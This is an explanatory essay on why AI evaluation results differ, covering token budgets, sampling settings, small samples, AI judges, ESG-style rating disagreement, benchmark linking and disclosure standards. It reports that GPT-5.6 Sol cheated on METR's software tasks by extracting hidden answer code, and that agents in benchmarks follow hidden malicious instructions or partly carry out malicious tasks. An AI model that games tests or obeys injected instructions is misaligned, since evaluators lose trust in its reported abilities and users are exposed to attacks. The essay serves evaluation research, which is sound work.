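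The institute allowed 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Its 3 successes in 10 attempts therefore reflect that limit, and a better-funded attacker might do better.

A larger token budget doesn't help every model. When the Network's members doubled the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, two open models solved almost no additional tasks. One of them ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set, but it had mostly been repeating itself. The AI Security Institute finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. A low limit can therefore hide a stronger model's lead, even when every model has the same limit.

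Using identical settings can also be misleading. The joint tests varied *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random as it increases. When it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier set of tasks fell by about 39%, while the other's changed much less. The second model had additional settings that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, so the same temperature allowed the two models different amounts of randomness. Seah and colleagues suggest choosing the best settings for each model in a quick trial before the main test.

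### The number of attempts

Evaluators who give a model ten attempts at a task can report the share that succeeded, or count the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Under the second rule, both Mythos Preview checkpoints solved The Last Ones. Under a rule requiring success in at least half the attempts, only the newer checkpoint solved it.

The number of times an evaluator runs each task affects the results for many tasks. In the joint exercise, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks in the easier set on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so for 45. If an evaluator had run each task only once, whether roughly half of them were recorded as solved would have depended partly on luck.

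Ten attempts also give only a rough idea of the true success rate. Here are the 95% confidence intervals for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which show the range of true rates that fit each result reasonably well:

| | Observed success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so any true rate in that range fits both results. If both checkpoints really finished the attack 45% of the time and we ran each one ten times, their results would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

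The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower and the institute describes its cyber results as stronger overall. But the step from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement and doesn't show that the success rate doubled. If the results had been 30 of 100 and 60 of 100, the intervals would have been about 21% to 40% and 50% to 70%, and luck would have been a very poor explanation. However, a hundred attempts would be expensive because each can use up to 100 million tokens.

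Measuring partial progress gives more information from the same number of attempts than counting complete successes, because it includes the steps completed in failed attempts. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Small samples are a particular problem when a threshold depends on whether a model can do something at all. A model that succeeds at an attack 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An evaluator could truthfully report that the model never completed the attack, although an attacker who kept trying would probably succeed.

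Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty. The AI Security Institute has just six cyber tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. Running each a thousand times would give precise success rates for those six tasks, but another evaluator with six different tasks could still get a different result.

### The judge

Two judges can mark the same response differently. In the February exercise, the AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The rate was between 6.7% and 8.9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages, including English.

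These disagreements are large compared with the differences in violation rate that separate some grades. With a reference rate of 4%, a model's AILuminate grade falls from Very Good to Poor as its violation rate rises from 2% to 12%. An 18.9% disagreement rate could move a model across that whole range if most of the judge's mistakes went in one direction.

The most common cause of disagreement was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would require. The AI judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

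Judging agents was harder. In the July exercise, one AI judge disagreed with humans 15% to 36% of the time, depending on the language, and the other 23% to 41%. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Humans marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but the AI judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but evaluators can't correct for this by making every score harsher. Both judges were stricter than the human annotators in Mandarin. In Farsi, the second judge was mostly too lenient about fraud, but slightly more often too strict than too lenient about sensitive information. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research on AI judges and cites a study that found low consistency across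 languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3.

Human annotators are an imperfect standard too. Some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and others disagreed about whether it was safe to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some apparent errors by AI judges may therefore be disagreements that two people could also have.

### When the model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that gets the right result by breaking the rules of the test. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

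METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Each choice has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software it didn't write. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

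The best way to score a model that cheats on a test also depends on the risk being assessed. An employer who wants working software gains nothing when a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test environment. But someone worried about hacking might reasonably count finding and exploiting that flaw as a dangerous skill, even though it makes the test a less reliable measure of software skill.

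If a developer had set a threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, the model would have crossed it under two of the three methods. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not far ahead of existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That seems more sensible than choosing one of the three numbers, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's own tests.

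### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Several of these causes can act at once. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested whether models flatter users, help with misuse, try to preserve themselves, report wrongdoing or could undermine safety tests (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic (Technology Magazine, *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*).

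Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse. That agreement is useful evidence because the two companies have different tests and interests.

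One report lists o4-mini among the models that resist jailbreaks, and the other lists it among those that help with misuse. Both could be right, because a jailbreak test measures whether a trick can overcome a model's refusal, not whether the model agrees to a harmful request made plainly.

The exercise is much less useful for ranking the two companies. Each used its own tests, so a model could do better because the other company's tests were easier. The companies also eased some external safeguards, and Anthropic's tests took place in simulated settings, so the results don't show how the finished products would behave. Each company presumably knew how to choose settings for its own models better than for its competitor's, which matters if settings can affect safety test results as much as they affected ARC-AGI-3 results.

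### Telling chance from method

Evaluators can estimate the effect of chance by repeating the same test with the same settings. More attempts reduce that effect but don't remove differences caused by method. If one evaluator allows 2.5 million tokens and another allows 100 million, running a thousand attempts each would only give them a more precise estimate of how much their results differ.

Luck doesn't explain the gap between METR's estimates of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, because both come from the same attempts and differ only in the scoring rule. It does contribute to the wide interval around each estimate. Luck is also a poor explanation for Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, since the Provider Adapter scored at least 35 points higher at every level of effort. It might explain smaller oddities in the same table, such as the model doing better with no reasoning than with a little. Luck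 alone could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones.

In the July cyber tests, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia started from a shared baseline and changed one thing at a time to find out which parts of the method affected the results. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success, and temperature affected only one of the two models. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the standard instructions, the better model solved 67.5% of the tasks in the easier benchmark and 10.5% in the harder one, although both consist of capture-the-flag problems.

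The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that instructions and tools never matter. The tests covered only two models and two variations of each kind, and the confidence intervals were wide. Both models also worked around the missing tools, for example by running Python from the command line. Removing Python from the computer would have been a harder test and might have given a different result.

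## Can ratings on different scales be compared?

Converting a rating from one scale to another requires both scales to measure the same thing, and most published AI safety ratings measure different things. Readers can still compare how two evaluators rank the same models. Statisticians can also put different tests on a common scale if enough models have scores on more than one of them, although this works much better for capability than for risk.

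### Why a "Good" isn't a yellow zone or a 640

Suppose a chatbot has a Good from AILuminate, a yellow zone for persuasion from the Shanghai laboratory and a 640 from Snyk. All three sound middling, so a buyer might assume that the evaluators agree. But the ratings have little in common:

| | Good | Yellow zone | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Answers to harmful prompts | Closeness to a threat scenario | Exposure to attacks in a planned use |
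| Reference point | The violation rate of a small open model | A scenario the laboratory wrote | A formula that runs from 0 to 1,000 |
| Direction | Higher grades are safer | Red is the most dangerous | Higher numbers are more dangerous |
| Type of scale | Five ordered grades | Three ordered zones | A number from multiplying likelihood by impact |

Reversing a scale is easy, but it doesn't change what the score measures. RiskRubric's scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Subtracting Snyk's 640 from 1,000 and dividing by ten gives 36, which fits that scale but isn't a RiskRubric score, because RiskRubric gives credit for good documentation and Snyk's formula doesn't.

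A formula can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, but a Snyk score and an AILuminate grade measure different things. A pattern across many models might still let us guess a model's Snyk score from its AILuminate grade, much as someone with enough weather records could predict rainfall from temperature. The guess would fail for models with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, which are the models for which a second rating is most useful.

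Matching percentiles gives a conversion between any two lists of numbers, so it can make scales look comparable when they aren't. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used this method to carry a cut-off from one capability scale to two others. On each new scale, it chose the value at the same percentile of the papers, which gave 94.7 for Chatbot Arena and 5.0 for the Artificial Analysis index. That's reasonable for scales that all aim to measure general capability. But the same method could match Snyk scores to AI Safety Index scores, even though the first rate models and the second rate companies.

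### Three reasons for a gap between two scores

Even when two evaluators use the same kind of number, their scores can differ for three reasons. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, separated them in a study of ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance:

- *Scope:* the raters cover different topics.
- *Measurement:* they cover the same topic but score it differently.
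- *Weight:* they give the same topic different importance.

Here is an invented example for an AI model. Rater 1 covers two topics and Rater 2 covers three:

| | Cyber | Bio | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's scores | 40 | 80 | not covered | 60 |
| Rater 1's weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | |
| Rater 2's scores | 50 | 80 | 20 | 38 |
| Rater 2's weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |

To explain the gap of 22 points, we can start with Rater 1's method and change one part at a time until it matches Rater 2's:

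| Change | New overall score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use Rater 2's cyber score (measurement) | (50 + 80) / 2 = 65 | +5 |
| Add privacy, with equal weights (scope) | (50 + 80 + 20) / 3 = 50 | −15 |
| Use Rater 2's weights (weight) | 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 38 | −12 |

The effects add up to −22. The measurement difference partly offsets the other two, so if the raters agreed on how to score cyber risk, their overall scores could be further apart.

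The size of each effect depends on the order of the steps. If we add privacy first, then change the weights, and replace the cyber score last, the effects are about −13.3 for scope, −10.7 for weight and +2 for measurement. Measurement accounts for 2 points instead of 5 because the cyber score has a weight of only 0.2 when we replace it. Both answers are valid, so anyone who publishes such a split should say how they calculated it.

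### What sustainability ratings show

Berg and colleagues compared the 2014 environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores that six agencies gave the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Credit raters have a fairly clear target, the probability that a borrower will default, while ESG raters partly decide for themselves what good performance is.

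To find the causes, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. To isolate measurement, they gave both agencies in a pair the same weights and compared their scores on the categories they shared. Categories that only one agency covered counted as scope, and the remainder was weight. Here are the results for three of the 15 pairs, and the average for all of them:

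| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Average of all pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably use similar data, which would explain why they rarely measure the same topic differently. Most other pairs of raters disagree mainly about measurement, even on matters of public record. The correlation was only 0.59 for whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board.

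Some of the measurement differences come from what the researchers call a rater effect. An agency that gives a company a high score in one category also tends to give it high scores in the others. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, so a company's scores for water and labour practices from the same agency aren't fully independent evidence.

The analogy with AI is closest for company grades, since the AI Safety Index and SaferAI also rely largely on public documents and have no agreed definition of what they're grading. For ratings of AI models, the method is more useful than the percentages. The ESG agencies scored the same companies in the same year, but AI evaluators often test different versions of a model. They also cover very different risks, so scope may account for more of their disagreement. But evaluators can rerun each other's tests if they have the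 materials, which should make measurement differences easier to trace.

The percentages also depend on how broadly each topic is defined. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. With a different, broader set of categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. Someone comparing AI ratings would face the same choice. A test of whether a model can write exploits and a test of whether it refuses to write phishing emails differ in measurement if "cyber" is one category, but in scope if it is split into two.

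Differences in weights explained little of the disagreement between ESG ratings under every method the researchers tried. That is a reason to doubt that agreeing on weights would bring AI ratings much closer together, although it would in the example above.

Ratings can still be informative when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores, though noisy, contain a real signal, especially about the relationship between companies' ESG performance and their stock returns.

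### Comparing rankings

Two evaluators with different scales can still put the same models in the same order. *Kendall's tau* measures how closely two orders agree. The evaluators agree on a pair of models if both rank the same one higher. Tau is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

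Suppose two evaluators rank five models from safest to least safe:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Evaluator 2 | C | A | B | E | D |

Five models make ten pairs. The evaluators disagree about the order of three pairs (A and C, B and C, and D and E) and agree about the other seven, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. Two random orders of five models would agree at least this well about 24% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the evaluators agree. That probability would fall below 5% only if they disagreed about at most one pair.

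The AI Safety Index and SaferAI meet that standard for the five companies they share. The index's overall grades from Summer 2026 and SaferAI's overall scores rank them in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places, so tau is 0.8. But the index uses SaferAI's indicators in one of its domains, so some agreement is built in, and the two sets of scores are about a year apart. The comparison also covers only companies, so it can't show whether ratings of models agree.

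Ranking works badly when a scale has few levels. The 15 systems on AILuminate's list form 105 pairs, and 35 of those pairs share a grade. The Shanghai laboratory rated all 18 models green for cyber offence, so its zones can't rank them on that risk. Tau-b, a version of tau, adjusts for ties, but it can't recover differences between systems with the same grade or zone.

### Do safety tests rank models alike?

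Some of the most direct evidence on models comes from running several safety benchmarks on the same ones. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal limits to hit a target.

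To compare all four rankings at once, the researchers used *Kendall's W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. They got 0.10 and concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in their table, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. W would average 0.25 for four unrelated rankings, so neither figure is evidence of agreement.

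Grok 4.20 did worst on AgentHarm but best on AgentDojo. Leaving out ties, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench ranked 47 pairs of models in opposite orders and 13 in the same order. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) was −0.53, which wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Two features of the data weaken the conclusion. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models with complete results scored zero, so the benchmark barely distinguished between them. The AgentDojo scores are also surprising, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an attack success rate of 100% there but followed none of InjecAgent's 50 hidden instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to highly capable agents following every instruction, including malicious ones, but such agents should have followed InjecAgent's instructions too.

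The AgentDojo scores may be reversed. The researchers calculated the attack success rate by subtracting a "security" score from 1, which would reverse the results if that score already counted successful attacks. Flipping the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56, which would be fairly strong agreement. The paper doesn't show that this error occurred, and the disagreement could also arise because the two benchmarks use different attacks. Still, the size of the change shows why readers should check the direction of each scale before concluding that two tests disagree.

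Small samples can also produce correlations by chance. Wang and colleagues at first found that models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising safe behaviour in R-Judge, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. A comparison of two published ratings that share only seven models could easily mislead in the same way.

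Scores on safety tests correlate more strongly when the tests measure similar behaviour. AgentHarm and another jailbreak test both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between them, with a wide 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety benchmarks and found very low correlations for many of them, but clear correlations among three jailbreak benchmarks.

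Two good tests should sometimes give different results. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on over-refusal, which means refusing harmless ones. An evaluator concerned mainly about misuse and another concerned mainly about unhelpful chatbots could therefore both be right while ranking the same models in nearly opposite orders.

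All these comparisons involve benchmarks that one team ran on its own set of models. Published ratings also differ in their model versions, harnesses and dates, so I expect them to agree less than similar benchmarks do. Ratings that average many topics might agree better, though, because some errors cancel out. In the ESG study, agencies' overall environmental scores had a higher average correlation (0.53) than their scores for water (0.36) or energy (0.38).

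### Linking tests through shared models

If some models have taken two tests, we can use their results to estimate how much harder one test is than the other, and then compare models that never took the same test. This is called *linking*. The Epoch Capabilities Index does it for general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the basic method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

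Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%.

Suppose three models have these results, and both tests have a slope of 1:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
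| Model Q | 73% | 50% |
| Model R | not tested | 73% |

We can set the difficulty of Test X at 0. Model P scores 50% on it, so P's capability is also 0. Model Q has a capability of 1 and scores 50% on Test Y, so Test Y's difficulty must be 1. Model R has a capability of 2, one unit above Test Y's difficulty. From these values, we can predict that R would score 88% on Test X and that P would score 27% on Test Y.

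The link depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had trained it on questions like those in Test Y and raised its score there to 73%, we would wrongly set Test Y's difficulty at 0 and R's capability at 1. More shared models make the link less sensitive to one unusual result.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted the scores.

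The last step is to fix the scale. The data can't determine where zero is or how big a unit is. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. The scale therefore needs two chosen fixed points, just as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 is above GPT-5 by half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A score of 160 has no meaning by itself, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the scale is arbitrary and has no maximum.

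Linking can produce a rough conversion between two published scales. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons for the models that had both, and a simple formula explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the index launched, a five-point increase on it corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. The conversion works because both measures track general capability, and it could fail for models that are unusually good at the tasks in only one of them.

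The method's main assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but find it useful. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. This is a minor problem for tracking overall progress but a serious one for rating risk, because the rating could miss a model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at designing viruses.

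### What a linked risk scale would need

A separate scale for each type of dangerous capability would partly solve that problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a version of the index that keeps the general index's benchmark difficulties and slopes but re-estimates each model's capability for a single field. Evaluators could do something similar for cyber offence or biology if enough models had been run on tests used for other models.

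It would be harder to link tests of safeguards or propensity. Before linking two tests, an evaluator should check that one number for each model predicts the results of both about as well as two separate numbers do. Desai and colleagues ran this check on their benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in both ways, measuring accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much better the predictions were with separate numbers:

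| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate numbers |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

Combining benchmarks into a single number therefore loses more information for safety than for capability, even when the benchmarks have the same label. A single scale makes little sense for refusal and over-refusal, because a model that scores better on one tends to score worse on the other.

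Evaluators can also link scales through shared test questions instead of shared models, as exam boards do when they repeat some questions from one year to the next. But the questions must work the same way each time. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both used AgentHarm but had no models in common. Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.11 in one study, and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.10 in the other. We can't conclude that the two models are about equally safe, because GPT-4o mini judged the answers in one study and GPT-5.4 in the other. If both teams had also tested a few of the same models, they could have estimated how much the judge affected the scores.

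Safeguard tests also change in difficulty over time. A jailbreak may stop working on new models once developers know about it, whereas a maths problem stays equally hard. If an old jailbreak fails on a new model, the linking formula would rate the model as safer in general, even though its developer may have blocked only that jailbreak. Evaluators would need to keep adding new attacks and run them on older models too, so that old and new results stay linked.

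Even a well-linked scale would measure risk only if its fixed points corresponded to known amounts of harm. If an evaluator built a cyber scale by fixing the scores of two models, as Epoch does, a new model's score could show that it was more dangerous than GPT-5 but not how many more break-ins to expect. To estimate that, the evaluator would need uplift studies or incident data for models at several points on the scale, along with the estimates of attempts and losses that any risk model requires.

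## What would make evaluators' results comparable?

Linking adjusts for differences between tests after evaluators have run them. Evaluators could also prevent some of those differences by reporting the same details, running the same tests or letting someone check their work. These remedies address different causes of disagreement.

Suppose one evaluator reports that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 70%. If both publish their settings, readers might learn that the first allowed 2.5 million tokens per task and the second allowed 100 million. That would probably explain the gap, but readers still wouldn't know what the first evaluator would have found with the larger budget. A shared test with a fixed budget would settle that. But if the second evaluator had dropped some failed attempts without disclosing it, someone would have to inspect its records to find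 out.

| Cause of disagreement | Reporting the same details | Running the same test | Checking the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version or safeguards | Shows the difference | Removes it, if both test the same version | Confirms which version the evaluator tested |
| Harness, budget or judge | Shows the difference | Removes it | Confirms the settings |
| Topics or weights | Shows the difference | Removes it | Little effect |
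| Chance | Shows how large its effect could be | Little effect, unless the test requires more attempts | Little effect |
| Mistakes or bias | Sometimes exposes them | Little effect | Can find them |

### What evaluators should disclose

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators state at least the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

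If an AI model judges the answers, evaluators should report the model's version, its prompt and how far people checked its verdicts. They should also say when they wrote their questions, because the correct answers to some questions, such as "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", change over time.

The institute wants almost every result to come with a confidence interval. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better.

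Readers can learn more if they also have the results for each question. Suppose both models answered the same 100 questions, and the first scored 83 and the second 87. If they differed on only four questions, the second model got all four right. That would happen about 6% of the time if the models were equally good. If they differed on 30 questions, the second model got 17 of them right and the first got 13. With equally good models, the second would have at least that large a lead about 29% of the time. The first case is therefore better evidence of a real difference.

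Some information should stay private. The institute's examples are questions about making weapons, details of working jailbreaks, and test questions that developers could train on. It suggests that evaluators share more with trusted bodies, such as government institutes, and give developers the findings they need to fix vulnerabilities. This is sensible, but it means the public will find it hardest to replicate tests of the most dangerous abilities.

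### What the institutes have agreed

Canada's post is part of the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government bodies that ran the joint tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should set their objectives before they start, describe each evaluation separately, estimate the uncertainty, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them.

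The members left open how flexible a report template should be. A rigid template makes reports easier to compare, but one designed for multiple-choice questions may have no place to record the tools an agent used. They also left open whether evaluators should use risk models. Two evaluators could therefore follow every agreed principle while one reports a test score and the other estimates how much harm the tested ability could cause.

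The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. The document distinguishes between how evaluators obtain answers and how they score them. Under the guidance, scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, marking guides and judges. Prompts and settings should be the same only if the purpose of the test requires it. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use the prompt that works best for that model, even if another model needs a different one.

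The guidance covers only part of what published ratings do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals, so it doesn't cover AILuminate or the Aymara matrix. It also excludes propensity tests and the interpretation of results, the stage at which a score becomes a "high" or a "yellow". According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the best practices the Network develops next will focus particularly on agents.

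Much of the guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. Its voluntary practices cover choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that the right harness depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. It recommends that evaluators comparing models keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. Evaluators testing safeguards should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker they have in mind.

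OpenAI also recommends that reports explain how the evaluator dealt with cheating, which greatly affected METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. It further recommends giving the expected cost of a success where possible. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $200, a success costs $4,000 on average. A criminal gang that expects a large ransom might gladly pay that, so a 5% success rate is not necessarily reassuring.

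The advice is good, but OpenAI has an interest in the choice of harness. It asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding-agent software. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. If Codex suits OpenAI's models better than other developers' models, that comparison would favour OpenAI even though everyone used the same harness.

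### How Every Eval Ever records a result

Disclosures are easier to use if they are all in the same format. Every Eval Ever, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, provides a format and a public database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four blocks of information. The examples here are invented:

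| Block | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and how | A university team, using the Inspect harness |
| Model | Which model, and how the evaluator ran it | Model K, through the developer's online service |
| Configuration | The settings for generating answers | Temperature 0.7 |
| Results | The score and how to interpret it | 0.12, the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better |

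Contributors can also add the model's answer to each prompt. A clear note on how to interpret the scores would let readers check whether a high score is good or bad, which would help with problems like the AgentDojo scores that may be reversed.

Sometimes this information is enough to make two results comparable. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and evaluators report it per word, per byte or per token. If a text has 100 words and 130 tokens, a perplexity of 8 per token is the same result as about 15 per word. Anyone who knows the units and the two counts can convert exactly between them. No such formula exists for temperature, so if two evaluators used different temperatures, a reader has to rerun the test to compare their results.

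A common format can't supply details that nobody disclosed. The researchers found that model providers named the platform that served their model only 2% of the time, and gave important settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. Every Eval Ever accepts records with blank fields because requiring complete records would exclude a lot of useful data, and the blanks at least show readers which details are missing.

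When two results for the same model conflict, the database keeps both. This is better than keeping only the newest or the highest, because the conflict may reveal a difference in how the tests were run. Researchers at Hugging Face investigated conflicting scores for a Llama model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and traced them to different harnesses. The project's team also reran tasks from Stanford's HELM leaderboards. Most results matched the official ones, and the team found that procedural faults had caused the mismatches.

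The database had about 230,000 results when IBM Research described it, but it mainly covers tests of single models on text. It only partly supports tests in which several agents interact.

The project has also produced a companion format for documenting benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices, which the researchers were using in an unfinished Delphi study to find standards that experts agree on. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions over several rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

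### One method with several scanners

RiskRubric's second version takes the step from shared reporting to a shared method. The original had one testing engine, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls a *scanner*. Under the plan that Catteddu describes, Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk each operate a scanner, while the Alliance controls the method. A scanner has to meet five conditions:

- It covers the required indicators for at least one type of system (models, agents or MCP servers).
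- It keeps the raw records of its tests for audit.
- It states which version of the method it uses.
- Its operator discloses when it is scoring its own product or an affiliate's.
- It produces stable scores when it tests the same target again, "within reasonable bounds".

None of these conditions requires different scanners to agree. In measurement science, *repeatability* means that one laboratory gets similar results when it repeats a test, and *reproducibility* means that different laboratories do. The last condition covers only repeatability. Here are invented scores for one model:

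| | First run | Second run | Third run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | 71 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| Scanner 2 | 55 | 54 | 56 | 55 |

Both scanners are stable to within two points, but their averages differ by 17 points. This could happen if they test the same indicators with different prompts and Scanner 2's jailbreaks are stronger.

RiskRubric's new confidence index makes this more important, because the index depends on how many scanners contributed to a score. Unless it also depends on how closely the scanners agree, a combined score from these two would get a higher confidence rating than a score from either one alone. The combined score may well be more accurate, but readers should also know that the scanners disagree.

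The Alliance could check whether scanners agree by having them all rate the same ten systems and publishing the differences. If Scanner 2's scores were always about 17 points lower, the Alliance could correct for the gap. If they were 30 points lower for some systems and 10 points higher for others, no single correction would work, and buyers shouldn't compare the two scanners' scores.

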